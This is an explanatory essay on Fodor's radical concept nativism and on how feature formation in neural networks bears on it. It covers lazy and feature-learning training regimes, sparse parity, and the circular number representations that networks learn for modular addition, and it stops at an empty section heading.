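# Feature formation during neural network training and whether new primitive representations can be acquired

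## Fodor's argument that primitive concepts cannot be learned, and how a neural network could test it

Concept nativism is the view, in philosophy of mind and cognitive science, that most or all primitive concepts are innate rather than learned. In this debate, concepts are the mental representations that make up thoughts. A person with the concept CHOCOLATE can think about chocolate, want some and go and get it. (Capitals mark concepts, as opposed to words or things.) A concept is complex if it is made up of other concepts, as BROWN COW is made up of BROWN and COW, and primitive if it is not. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) defended the most extreme version of the view, radical concept nativism, which holds that even CARBURETOR, like RED, is not learned.

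Few people have accepted that conclusion, but finding the error in the argument has been much harder. The philosophers Laurence and Margolis point out in *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002) that several prominent linguists and psychologists accept the argument's logic and dispute only one of its factual premises.

Artificial neural networks can provide evidence that studies of children cannot. A network's weights start as random numbers, and researchers can save a copy of the network and examine it at any point in training. Seymour Papert, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, saw early that a learner with a fully known starting state could inform the dispute over innateness. In *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, he expected that such work could both show how a learner acquires structures that others had thought innate and reveal unsuspected structures that would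 greatly help development if they were innate.

### The argument, premise by premise

Fodor gave a compact statement of the argument at a 2005 symposium, whose transcript is the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor’s Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). It runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about it and test them against experience.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts the learner already has, so nobody can learn a primitive concept.
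3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts.

Laurence and Margolis illustrate the hypothesis-testing premise with a card-sorting experiment taken from Fodor. An experimenter shows someone a series of cards, asks which are "flurg", an invented word, and after each answer says whether it was right. Suppose the flurg cards are the green ones. The person may first guess that flurg cards have circles on them, find that a red circle is not flurg, and eventually settle on green. Fodor thinks that all concept learning has this form, partly because nobody has described a workable alternative, and partly because of what the word "learning" implies. If someone learns COW from meeting cows, the meetings must serve as evidence about what COW applies to. Critics attack this premise more than any other. The developmental psychologist Carey, in *On Learning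 New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, cites animals that avoid a food after a single bout of nausea, which looks like learning but involves no choice among hypotheses.

The card sorter needed the concept GREEN to form the hypothesis that flurg cards are green, and to notice which cards counted for or against it. So the sorter learned a fact about a word but gained no new concept. Fodor calls this belief fixation and insists that it is different from acquiring a concept. The same reasoning does not seem to apply to a complex concept such as GREEN OR SQUARE, because the learner can assemble it from GREEN and SQUARE during the experiment and can describe all the evidence in terms of those parts.

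Fodor did not think this part of the argument was new. He told the 2005 audience that Locke and Hume had thought it obvious that primitive concepts are innate. The blog post *Fodor on concepts* (2013) similarly says that the philosopher W. V. Quine, though skeptical of innate ideas, agreed that induction needs some built-in starting point to determine the range of hypotheses.

The remaining premise, that most concepts are primitive, determines how radical the conclusion is. Fodor supports it by arguing that attempts to define concepts keep failing, and his best-known example is the verb "paint". If painting something means covering it with paint, then a paint factory that explodes and covers bystanders with paint has painted them. If an agent has to do the covering, then someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers their own shoes has painted them. Requiring the agent to intend the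 covering does not help, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint but was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. Even if covering the surface has to be the agent's main intention, Michelangelo would count as painting the tip of his brush each time he dipped it in the pot.

Many psychologists would answer that concepts are prototypes, or bundles of typical properties, and need no strict definitions. Fodor replies that prototypes do not combine the way concepts do. The typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which resembles neither the typical pet nor the typical fish.

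This is decent evidence against definitions but weaker evidence against internal structure of every kind. Laurence and Margolis observe that Fodor gives no principled reason for treating definitions as the only candidate for that structure. An adult English speaker knows at least 60,000 words, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* has, by Fodor's estimate, about half a million. If the premise does stand, innate concepts would have to cover all of those, along with words that nobody has coined yet.

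### What changed between 1975 and 2008

Fodor repeatedly revised the argument, and each version makes a different claim about what a learner cannot do. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) compares three versions.

The 1975 version of Fodor's argument, in *The Language of Thought*, is about expressive power, which is the range of things a system can represent given its primitives and its rules for combining them. A learner with CAUSE, GO and UP can build a concept of lifting, on which x lifts y when x causes y to go up. In Rule and Piantadosi's notation, LIFT(x, y) = CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)). The new concept is useful, but the learner could already express it. If the learner could not build a concept from its primitives, it could not state that concept as a hypothesis either. Fodor concludes that learning never adds expressive power. Rule and Piantadosi compare this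 to programming in Python, where no program enables the language to express something it could not express before. The same limit holds in statistical models of learning. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the data, so evidence can shift belief among the original hypotheses but cannot add a new one.

In 1981 Fodor added the claim that made the view notorious, that nearly all single-word concepts are primitive and therefore innate. He still allowed that complex concepts could be acquired. He suggested that a mind might at first hold a complex concept only as a candidate hypothesis, cut off from memory, perception and reasoning, and make it available for general use once the evidence had confirmed it. Fodor ended the paper by admitting that he was not convinced by its conclusion.

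By *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor had dropped the exception for complex concepts and no longer needed the premise about primitives. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, quote his new verdict that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused". To test whether the things a concept applies to are the ones that are green or triangular, a learner must already be able to think of things as green or triangular, and on his account anyone who can do that has the concept. Fodor had made the same point about BACHELOR in 2005. Even if it means UNMARRIED MAN, a person who can entertain the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men already has the concept. Margolis and Laurence argue that learning a complex concept need not be circular, because a learner can confirm its pieces before putting them together.

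The 2008 version makes a stronger claim about learning and a weaker one about innateness. Fodor now held that it is possible for a concept to be neither learned nor innate. A person first learns a stereotype by ordinary induction, but the stereotype is not yet a concept. The brain then "locks" onto the property that the stereotype points to, through a process that has no psychological explanation. Fodor said little about how this might work, except to suggest that it might resemble a system settling into the nearest of several stable states. Margolis and Laurence note that on this view there may be no innate concepts at all.

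The claim that nobody learns a primitive concept is the right one to test because, as Rule and Piantadosi stress, it stayed the same through all of this.

### Triggering

Fodor proposed in 1981 that people acquire primitive concepts through triggering rather than learning, meaning that experience makes an innate concept available without giving evidence for its content. *50,000 Innate Concepts* explains that an innate concept in this sense need not be usable at birth and may remain unavailable until the right stimulus occurs. Fodor modeled triggering on imprinting in animals and on parameter setting in Chomsky's theory of grammar, where a small amount of exposure settles something that biology has largely prepared.

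Fodor uses a deliberately silly example to show how triggering differs from learning. Someone hits their head on a hard surface and comes round with a new concept. The blow caused the change, but nobody would call it learning, because a bump on the head is not evidence about anything. The same goes for swallowing a pill or having surgeons implant the concept. Rule and Piantadosi add the example of a person who acquires the concept SATURN on first seeing a swan. Triggering resembles these cases because it is what Fodor calls brute-causal, meaning that the stimulus causes the concept without any reasoning in between. It differs because the organism's biology specifies in advance which concepts are available and which stimuli release them, whereas nothing specifies which concept a bump on the head will produce.

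Fodor saw a problem with treating the link between experience and concept as brute-causal. If experience triggers concepts without providing evidence for them, it is odd that people get DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from zebras. Learning from evidence would easily explain the match. For much the same reason, the philosopher Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, denies that most word-sized concepts are triggered, though he agrees with Fodor that people do not acquire them by confirming definitions.

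The distinction between triggering and learning could be tested in a neural network. If training data only trigger representations that are already present, changing the data should affect whether or how soon a given representation appears, but not what it represents. If what it represents changes in step with the data, triggering is a poor description. Whether "learning" is a good one depends on how much reasoning a process must involve to count as learning.

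### What a neural network is and how training changes it

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, and each unit multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing any negative total with zero. In symbols, a layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W holds the weights, b is a list of constants that training also adjusts, and f is the simple function. The numbers in h, called the layer's activations, change with every input, but the weights stay fixed once training is over, so any lasting abilities the network has are in the weights.

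Before training, a program fills in the weights at random, usually with small values. This is the initialization. Training then compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the error. Gradient descent changes each weight w by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose, and η sets the size of the step. A large training run repeats this update over a huge number of examples. Researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at particular steps, and can go back to them later.

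Nothing in the rule refers to a hypothesis or to a list of candidate concepts. This does not refute Fodor, who could say that the hypotheses are implicit, but a Fodorian would then have to find them.

At the Cognitive Science Society symposium, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland presented a small network that took as input one of eight living things (a canary, a robin, two fish, two trees and two flowers) and a context such as "can" or "has". It had to output the right properties, for example that a canary can fly and sing while a pine can only grow. The weights started small and random, so the hidden layer, between input and output, represented all eight items nearly alike. During training, the representations of animals separated from those of plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items from each other.

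Rogers conceded that the input and output properties were built in, as something like proto-concepts, so a nativist could regard the groupings as combinations of what the modelers had supplied. A further simulation is harder to explain that way. It used four sets of eight items. The sets shared no inputs or outputs, but each had the same internal pattern of similarities, and all of them passed through the same hidden layer. After training, that layer tended to group items by their role in their own set, which no input or output unit represented, though the match was rough at the finer levels.

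McClelland drew the general lesson that the hidden layer does not need to have DOG before the network can learn that dogs bark. Random hidden units give both halves of the network a crude starting point, and the two halves then improve together, so neither has to come first. Fodor answered that this was a theory of how to map inputs to outputs, whereas having a concept means being able to think about something.

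Researchers study what a hidden layer represents by looking for features. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations whose strength tracks some property of the input. Take a layer with three units and activations (2, 1, 0). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the strength of the feature is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. No single unit needs to correspond to the property. Researchers also use "feature" to mean something in the world, such as a dog's snout. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known interpretability papers that switch between the two meanings. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the thing it stands for the content. From here on, "feature" means the vehicle. A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out one computation, such as the weights that turn edge features into a feature for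 curves.

The simplest tool for finding a feature is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property of the input from the network's activations. They choose the property, label many inputs as having it or lacking it, and fit a direction that separates the activations of the two groups. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the probe can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

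Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features without naming the property beforehand. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, often many more than the layer has units, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the coefficients f equal to zero. Training penalizes both the gap between the sum and the real activations and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty keeps the sum short. Researchers then collect the inputs that give a coefficient a high value and try to identify what those inputs have in common. The dictionary depends partly on its size and on the strength of the penalty, so its entries are not simply a list of the features in the network.

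### Whether a feature can stand in for a concept

A feature need not be a concept in Fodor's sense. For Fodor, concepts combine systematically into thoughts, and having a concept means being able to think about the property it expresses. A direction whose activation increases in the presence of fur might meet neither condition. Fodor was especially opposed to identifying concepts with skills such as sorting, which is much of what networks do.

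Fodor's argument can still be applied to features because its central premise is about learning in general, not just human thought. He told the symposium that every account of how a learner goes beyond its data is a version of hypothesis testing. If a network acquires, in response to evidence, a representation that is not composed of others in the same system, a defender of Fodor has to argue for one of two available replies: that the process was not learning, or that the difference between features and concepts saves the premise. Rule and Piantadosi think the reasoning extends to any system that fits parameters to data, including deep networks, because the designer fixes the range of possible weights before training starts.

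In 2005, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky raised a version of the point about possible weights in a comment from the audience. If the hypothesis space is defined as all the states a learning system could end up in, then learning never produces anything new. Smolensky thought this was a tautology, and asked whether it was what the dispute had really been about. Fodor called the argument trivializing and insulting. On his view, hypotheses have logical form, an internal structure that determines what follows from them and what would confirm them, and a point in a space of outcomes has no such structure. So a nativist who says that a feature was innate because some setting of the weights would produce it is relying on an argument that Fodor rejected. The argument is also weaker than the Python comparison, because a new Python program consists of operations the language already has, while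 a new setting of the weights does not consist of features the network already has.

### Expressible, decodable and used

A feature can therefore be "already there" in three senses. It is expressible if some setting of the weights would produce it, decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, and used if the network's output depends on it. These distinctions are a working tool for asking the same question about very different cases, and do not come from Fodor or the interpretability literature.

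In a hypothetical example, a small language model reads text one character at a time and predicts the next character. The feature of interest represents being inside a quotation. Its activation becomes strong after an opening quotation mark and weak again after the closing one.

The feature is expressible if some set of weights would let the network remember the opening quotation mark as it reads on. Expressibility depends only on the architecture, so it is the same for every network with that design, trained or not. A network that sees only the latest character, for example, could not represent being inside a quotation with any set of weights.

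Next, suppose researchers train a probe on the activations of the network at initialization, and it classifies text as inside or outside a quotation with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That could easily happen, because random weights still mix earlier characters into later activations. The feature is then decodable before the network is trained. This result calls for caution, because the probe was itself trained on labels from people who already had the concept of a quotation.

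Researchers can test whether the network uses the feature by erasing that direction from the activations and measuring how the predictions change. In a trained model, erasing it might make the model stop closing its quotations. In the untrained model, erasing it also changes the output a little, because random weights pass everything forward, but the change has nothing to do with quotations and so doesn't count as using the feature. If the effect on quotations first appears at the checkpoint for step 3,000, the network began using the feature at roughly that point.

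The philosopher Georges Rey draws a similar distinction in the debate over how children acquire concepts. He separates the concepts a mind possesses, which could become available to it, from those that are manifest, which are available now for thought and action. This is close to the distinction between the features a network can express and those it uses. Carey answers that possession in Rey's sense is "unproblematic, but empty", since even the firmest opponent of nativism agrees that people are able to acquire the concepts they end up with. Her reply seems right as far as it goes, and it implies that finding a feature expressible at initialization gives very little support to nativism.

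Decodability is harder to judge. A feature that a probe can read from an untrained network, but that the network does not yet use, is the closest analogue here to an innate concept that has not yet been triggered. Researchers can compare the direction the probe found at initialization with the direction the trained network relies on. If the two coincide, training put to use something that was present from the start, but if they are unrelated, the probe's early success is little evidence of where the later feature came from.

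## Learning with features fixed at initialization

A network can learn a task well without forming any new feature. The simplest case is a random-feature model, in which a program draws a large set of functions at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the weight on each one. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, write such a model as

f(x) = (θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + … + θ_P f_P(x)) / √P

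where f₁ to f_P are the random functions, and training changes only the numbers θ₁ to θ_P. A two-layer network turns into a model of this kind if researchers freeze its first layer, since each hidden unit then computes a fixed random function of the input. None of these functions need respond to cats in particular for some weighted sum of them to separate photographs of cats from photographs of dogs.

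Ordinary training adjusts every layer, so one would expect it to do more than this. Under some conditions it hardly does.

### Linearizing a network

Let θ₀ stand for all the weights at initialization. If training moves the weights only slightly, the output is roughly its starting value plus, for each weight, the slope times the change:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σ_p (θ_p − θ₀,_p) · g_p(x)

Here g_p(x) is ∂f/∂θ_p, the rate at which the output for input x changes with weight p, evaluated at θ₀. There is one such function for each weight, and the initialization fixes all of them. The right-hand side is the linearized network. It can be a complicated function of x, but training it only changes the coefficients on the g_p.

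In the linear approximation, a hidden unit cannot change which inputs it responds to. For example, the unit f(x) = a · max(0, w·x) is active only when w·x is positive. At the initial weights a₀ and w₀, its slope with respect to a is max(0, w₀·x), and its slope with respect to w is a₀x if w₀·x is positive and zero otherwise. Both slopes are zero unless w₀·x is positive, so the linearized unit responds to the same inputs however long training lasts. In the real network, w can turn toward a more useful direction, and the unit then responds to different inputs.

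The neural tangent kernel summarizes the fixed functions in a single measure of similarity between inputs:

K(x, x′) = Σ_p g_p(x) · g_p(x′)

If K is large for two photographs, a training step that corrects the network's answer on one also shifts its answer on the other. The kernel therefore determines how a linearized network generalizes. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a limit that depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of its initial weights, and that it stays constant throughout training. As width grows, each hidden activation changes less during training, but there are so many activations that their combined effect on the output remains large. In this limit, the architecture determines which inputs the network treats as similar, regardless of the data.

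### What makes training lazy

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave this behavior its name and showed that it does not require enormous networks. What matters is scale. If a network's output is multiplied by a large number α, a tiny movement of the weights changes the output a great deal, so the loss can fall to zero before the features have had time to change. For squared error, they show that training is lazy when the following quantity is much smaller than 1:

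κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

The first factor is the initial error, Df is the slope of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²f is how fast that slope changes. Multiplying f by α multiplies D²f in the numerator by α and the denominator by α². If the initial output is close to zero, κ therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/α.

Larger initial weights have a similar effect. Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units to imitate another with three, using 15 points in two dimensions. When the initial weights were small, the hidden units turned until they lined up with the other network's three directions, but when the weights were large, the units barely moved. The training data was fitted almost perfectly in both cases, but in a 100-dimensional version of the task, error on new data grew with the scale of the initial weights.

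Whether a very wide network's features change during training depends on how the network is scaled with width. A two-layer network with m hidden units becomes lazy as m grows if its output is the sum over units divided by √m, but not if it is the sum divided by m. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this to deeper networks. They studied parameterizations, which are rules for scaling the initial weights and the learning rate with width. They proved that if a parameterization keeps training stable and lets the output change, then at infinite width either the features change or the network follows a fixed kernel.

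Yang and Hu illustrated the difference with Word2Vec, an early method for learning a vector for each word from text. After training, the vectors for American cities and states were still essentially random in the kernel limit, but in the feature-learning limit the cities separated from the states. Yang and Hu recommend a parameterization called μP, which lets every layer change as much as it can without making training unstable.

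### Which regime practical networks are in

Networks trained from scratch mostly seem to be in the feature-learning regime. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues obtained these results:

| Model | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| ResNet, linearized | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.7% |
| Random features (earlier result) | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, standard training | 89.7% |
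| ResNet, standard training | 91.0% |

The linearized networks could not fit their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a numerical problem. The gap of some 30 points therefore exaggerates the value of learned features. The random-feature result is a fairer comparison, at only about seven points below the best network.

Yang and Hu's theory implies that very wide networks with standard initialization should become either lazy or unstable, yet developers train large language models this way with good results. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, trace the discrepancy to the loss function. Under squared error, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/width. Language models use cross-entropy loss, which first converts the raw outputs into probabilities, so the raw outputs can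 grow very large without destabilizing training. In their analysis of plain gradient descent, this permits a learning rate proportional to 1/√width, at which hidden layers keep learning features however wide they are. The input layer's features, however, change less and less as width increases. Experiments on GPT-style models with up to 1.4 billion parameters broadly supported the theory.

Depth can also make parts of a network lazy. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of scaling down these outputs as the number of blocks L grows. When each output is multiplied by 1/√L, the blocks behave more and more like their linearized versions. Multiplying by 1/L avoids this. The 1/L scheme used 12% less computation than μP in well-proportioned models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, and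 34% less in very deep ones. Dey and colleagues attribute the saving to settings that stay well tuned as depth grows, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of laziness.

The weights themselves also provide simpler evidence. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* examined checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Many of the weight matrices lost their initial bell-shaped distribution early in training, some within a few thousand of about 140,000 steps. That is hard to reconcile with weights that barely move, although it doesn't show which features formed.

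The regime may change partway through training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the tangent kernel of an image model over 800 passes through its training data. The kernel changed sharply during the first 50 passes and was nearly constant by about the 200th. The measurement used only ten images, but the result is consistent with features forming early and later training mostly reweighting them.

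Something similar may happen when developers fine-tune a language model, training it further on a narrower task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) reports that this does not always happen by itself, but shows that penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights can bring it about. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives a compatible theoretical result, that the kernel of a pretrained transformer stays stable if the network is wide enough. The fixed features in these cases come from pretraining, not from random weights. A model could therefore learn a new skill in fine-tuning without gaining a feature.

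### The sparse parity task

In some tasks, a modest set of fixed features is nearly useless. Each input in the sparse parity task is a random string of bits, written as +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a few of them. The learner has to work out from examples which bits matter. With 50 bits, of which three matter, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible targets. Any two of these agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero, and a guess that gets two of the three bits right does no better than one that gets none. (Staircase functions, by contrast, include simpler parts that a learner can pick up first.)

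Fixed features fail here because the targets are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions, so the 19,600 targets span 19,600 dimensions, while D features span at most D. Averaged over all the targets, the best weighted sum of D features explains at most D/19,600 of the variance, which is about 5% for 1,000 features.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states a related limit for classification, in which large weights can partly compensate for a shortage of features. Let D be the number of features and R the maximum overall size of the weights, and scale the features so that their values on any input form a vector of length at most 1. If D × R² is less than ε² × 19,600, then for at least one target the hinge loss stays above 1 − ε. For small ε, the learner therefore does little better on that target than a model that always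 outputs zero, which has a hinge loss of 1.

Networks whose features can change during training are not subject to this limit. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parity tasks, including the one with 50 bits. In at least a fifth of runs at one or more learning rates, even networks with ten hidden units learned a target that depended on four of 30 bits. There are 27,405 such targets, and a network of that size has just over 300 weights, so its linearized version could account for only about 1% of the variance of an average target.

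For most of a typical run, neither the loss nor the accuracy improves, and then the error suddenly drops to zero. Barak and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved from initialization and found steady progress during this apparent standstill. Two other results also suggest that the network is not searching blindly for the right bits. Blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but they saw no such early successes in a million trials, and training time depended mainly on the initial weights, not on which random examples the network received. With small training sets, they also observed grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, which some researchers explain as a shift from lazy to feature learning.

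The progress comes from a small bias in the gradient. Suppose only the bits x₁ and x₂ matter, and consider a hidden unit whose weights all start at 1, so that it is active when most bits are positive. The gradient for the weight on x₁ depends on how x₁ × (x₁x₂), which equals x₂, correlates with the unit being active. Any single bit has some correlation with the majority. For an irrelevant bit x₃, the corresponding product is x₁x₂x₃, whose correlation with the majority is 49 times weaker when there are 51 bits. The first step therefore changes the weights on the relevant bits more than the others, and later steps amplify the difference.

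For ordinary two-layer networks, the proof by Barak and colleagues applies only when the number of relevant bits is even, the initial weights are specially chosen and the batches of examples are very large, so the evidence for the three-bit task is experimental. In both cases the initial weights make the network sensitive to the bias, but the labels provide the information about which bits matter.

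### Belief fixation over given features

Learning in the lazy regime has the structure that Fodor said all learning must have. The learner begins with a fixed stock of representations, and evidence changes only how much weight each one gets. The trained network may compute a function that no single representation in the stock computes, but that function is a weighted sum of the original representations, so the system could already express it. The match with Fodor's account is not complete, because random functions lack the logical form that he required of hypotheses.

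The feature-learning regime does not fit this description, because the data change the initial set of features. A defender of Fodor can still say that a parity is a product of input bits that the designers supplied, which would make it a complex representation and not a new primitive, and that reply is fair in this case. Sparse parity shows that training can produce a useful feature that the initial set could not approximate, but it does not show that the feature is primitive.

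Good performance on new data is weak evidence that a network has acquired a representation, because a random-feature model classified 84% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly without acquiring any. Simon and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but agree that it requires at least some change in the hidden activations for a given input. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) points out that networks can change their features in quite different ways and still count as "rich", the usual alternative name for the feature-learning regime.

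Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, make a direct comparison on a task that looks conceptual, in which a two-layer network must report whether two random vectors are the same. The test vectors never appear in training, so memorizing the training examples does not help.

In the feature-learning regime, some hidden units developed equal weights for the two vectors, and others developed opposite weights. When the vectors are the same, the opposite weights cancel, so only the equal-weight units respond. When the vectors differ, both kinds of unit respond, and the network answers "different" because it gives more weight to the opposite-weight units. Networks trained this way learned from few examples, and longer vectors made the task no harder.

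Lazily trained networks formed no units for sameness or difference. They could still solve the task, but the number of distinct training vectors they needed grew, at worst, with the square of the vectors' length. With enough training vectors, a lazy network also gives mostly correct answers about vectors that were not in its training set, so one has to inspect its hidden weights to tell that it lacks these units.

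## Modular addition: how a network comes to represent numbers as angles

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Small networks can learn the task perfectly, and researchers have worked out the learned algorithm from the weights and traced it back to the random initialization.

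The network usually receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. The input for 3 is a list of p entries, all zero except for a single 1, and the input for 4 has its 1 in a different position. In this encoding, 3 is no closer to 4 than to 90. If a trained network arranges the numbers in a meaningful order, that order must have come from the training examples.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. They named this delayed generalization grokking. The delay was longest when there were barely enough training examples for the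 network to generalize. With more examples, accuracy on the training entries and accuracy on the missing entries rose closer together.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried. It more than halved the training data needed, compared with most of the alternatives. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. In the plot, lines joining each number to the number 8 greater formed a ring.

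### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such rings are for. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table for p = 113. The network first replaces each symbol with a learned list of 128 numbers, its embedding. After training, the embeddings placed the numbers 0 to 112 around several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. With k = 1, the numbers appear in their usual order. With k = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn from the next, so neighbors on the circle differ by 8.

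Writing w for 2πk/p, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for all the frequencies in use. The candidate with the highest total is the network's answer.

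Adding b therefore means rotating a around the circle, and taking the remainder requires no separate step because a full turn leads back to the start.

Take p = 7 and the sum 3 + 5, which is 8 and leaves a remainder of 1. With k = 1, neighboring numbers are about 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. The score of each candidate j is cos(2πk(8 − j)/7):

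| Candidate j | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer its highest score, but it also gives some wrong answers scores nearly as high. These wrong answers differ between frequencies, so their high scores cancel in the sum.

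With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Frequency 14 alone would hardly separate the right answer, which scores 1, from an answer that is off by 8, which scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the trained network uses these circles to produce its answers. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from its output, the loss rose considerably, whereas deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also found ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

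### Circles that form before the network can generalize

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while ordinary performance seems not to improve. The restricted loss is the loss when only those five frequencies are kept in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed, so it stays low as long as the network relies on memorized answers.

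For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorizing and the circles contributed nothing. From then until about pass 9,400, the training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall, so the network was gradually switching from memorized answers to the circles. The test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized answers, which spoiled the general algorithm's results until weight decay removed the memorization.

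Barak and colleagues had found similar hidden progress on sparse parity, but they measured only how far the weights had moved. The measures used here track a known algorithm, but they depend on frequencies identified at the end of training, and Nanda and colleagues say the measures cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Other ways to add

The same circles can support a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes easy. When they fixed the attention to always weight both numbers equally, the network instead averaged the two numbers' points on each circle.

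The midpoint between two points on a circle lies on a line through the center, and the direction of the line depends only on the sum of the two angles. All pairs with the same sum share a line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines are shaped like slices. The score for candidate c becomes

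|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is a weakness because when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the center and every candidate scores close to zero. Adding circles helps, since two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. A Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

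Zhong and colleagues then varied how far attention could depart from equal weighting. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with weak attention or greater width tended to learn the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. By a strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of the deeper ones had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyze in detail.

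*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single procedure behind the known variants. It also notes that simple networks without attention use every available frequency, while transformers use far fewer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures, so these features are not limited to symbolic inputs.

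### How frequencies compete inside a hidden unit

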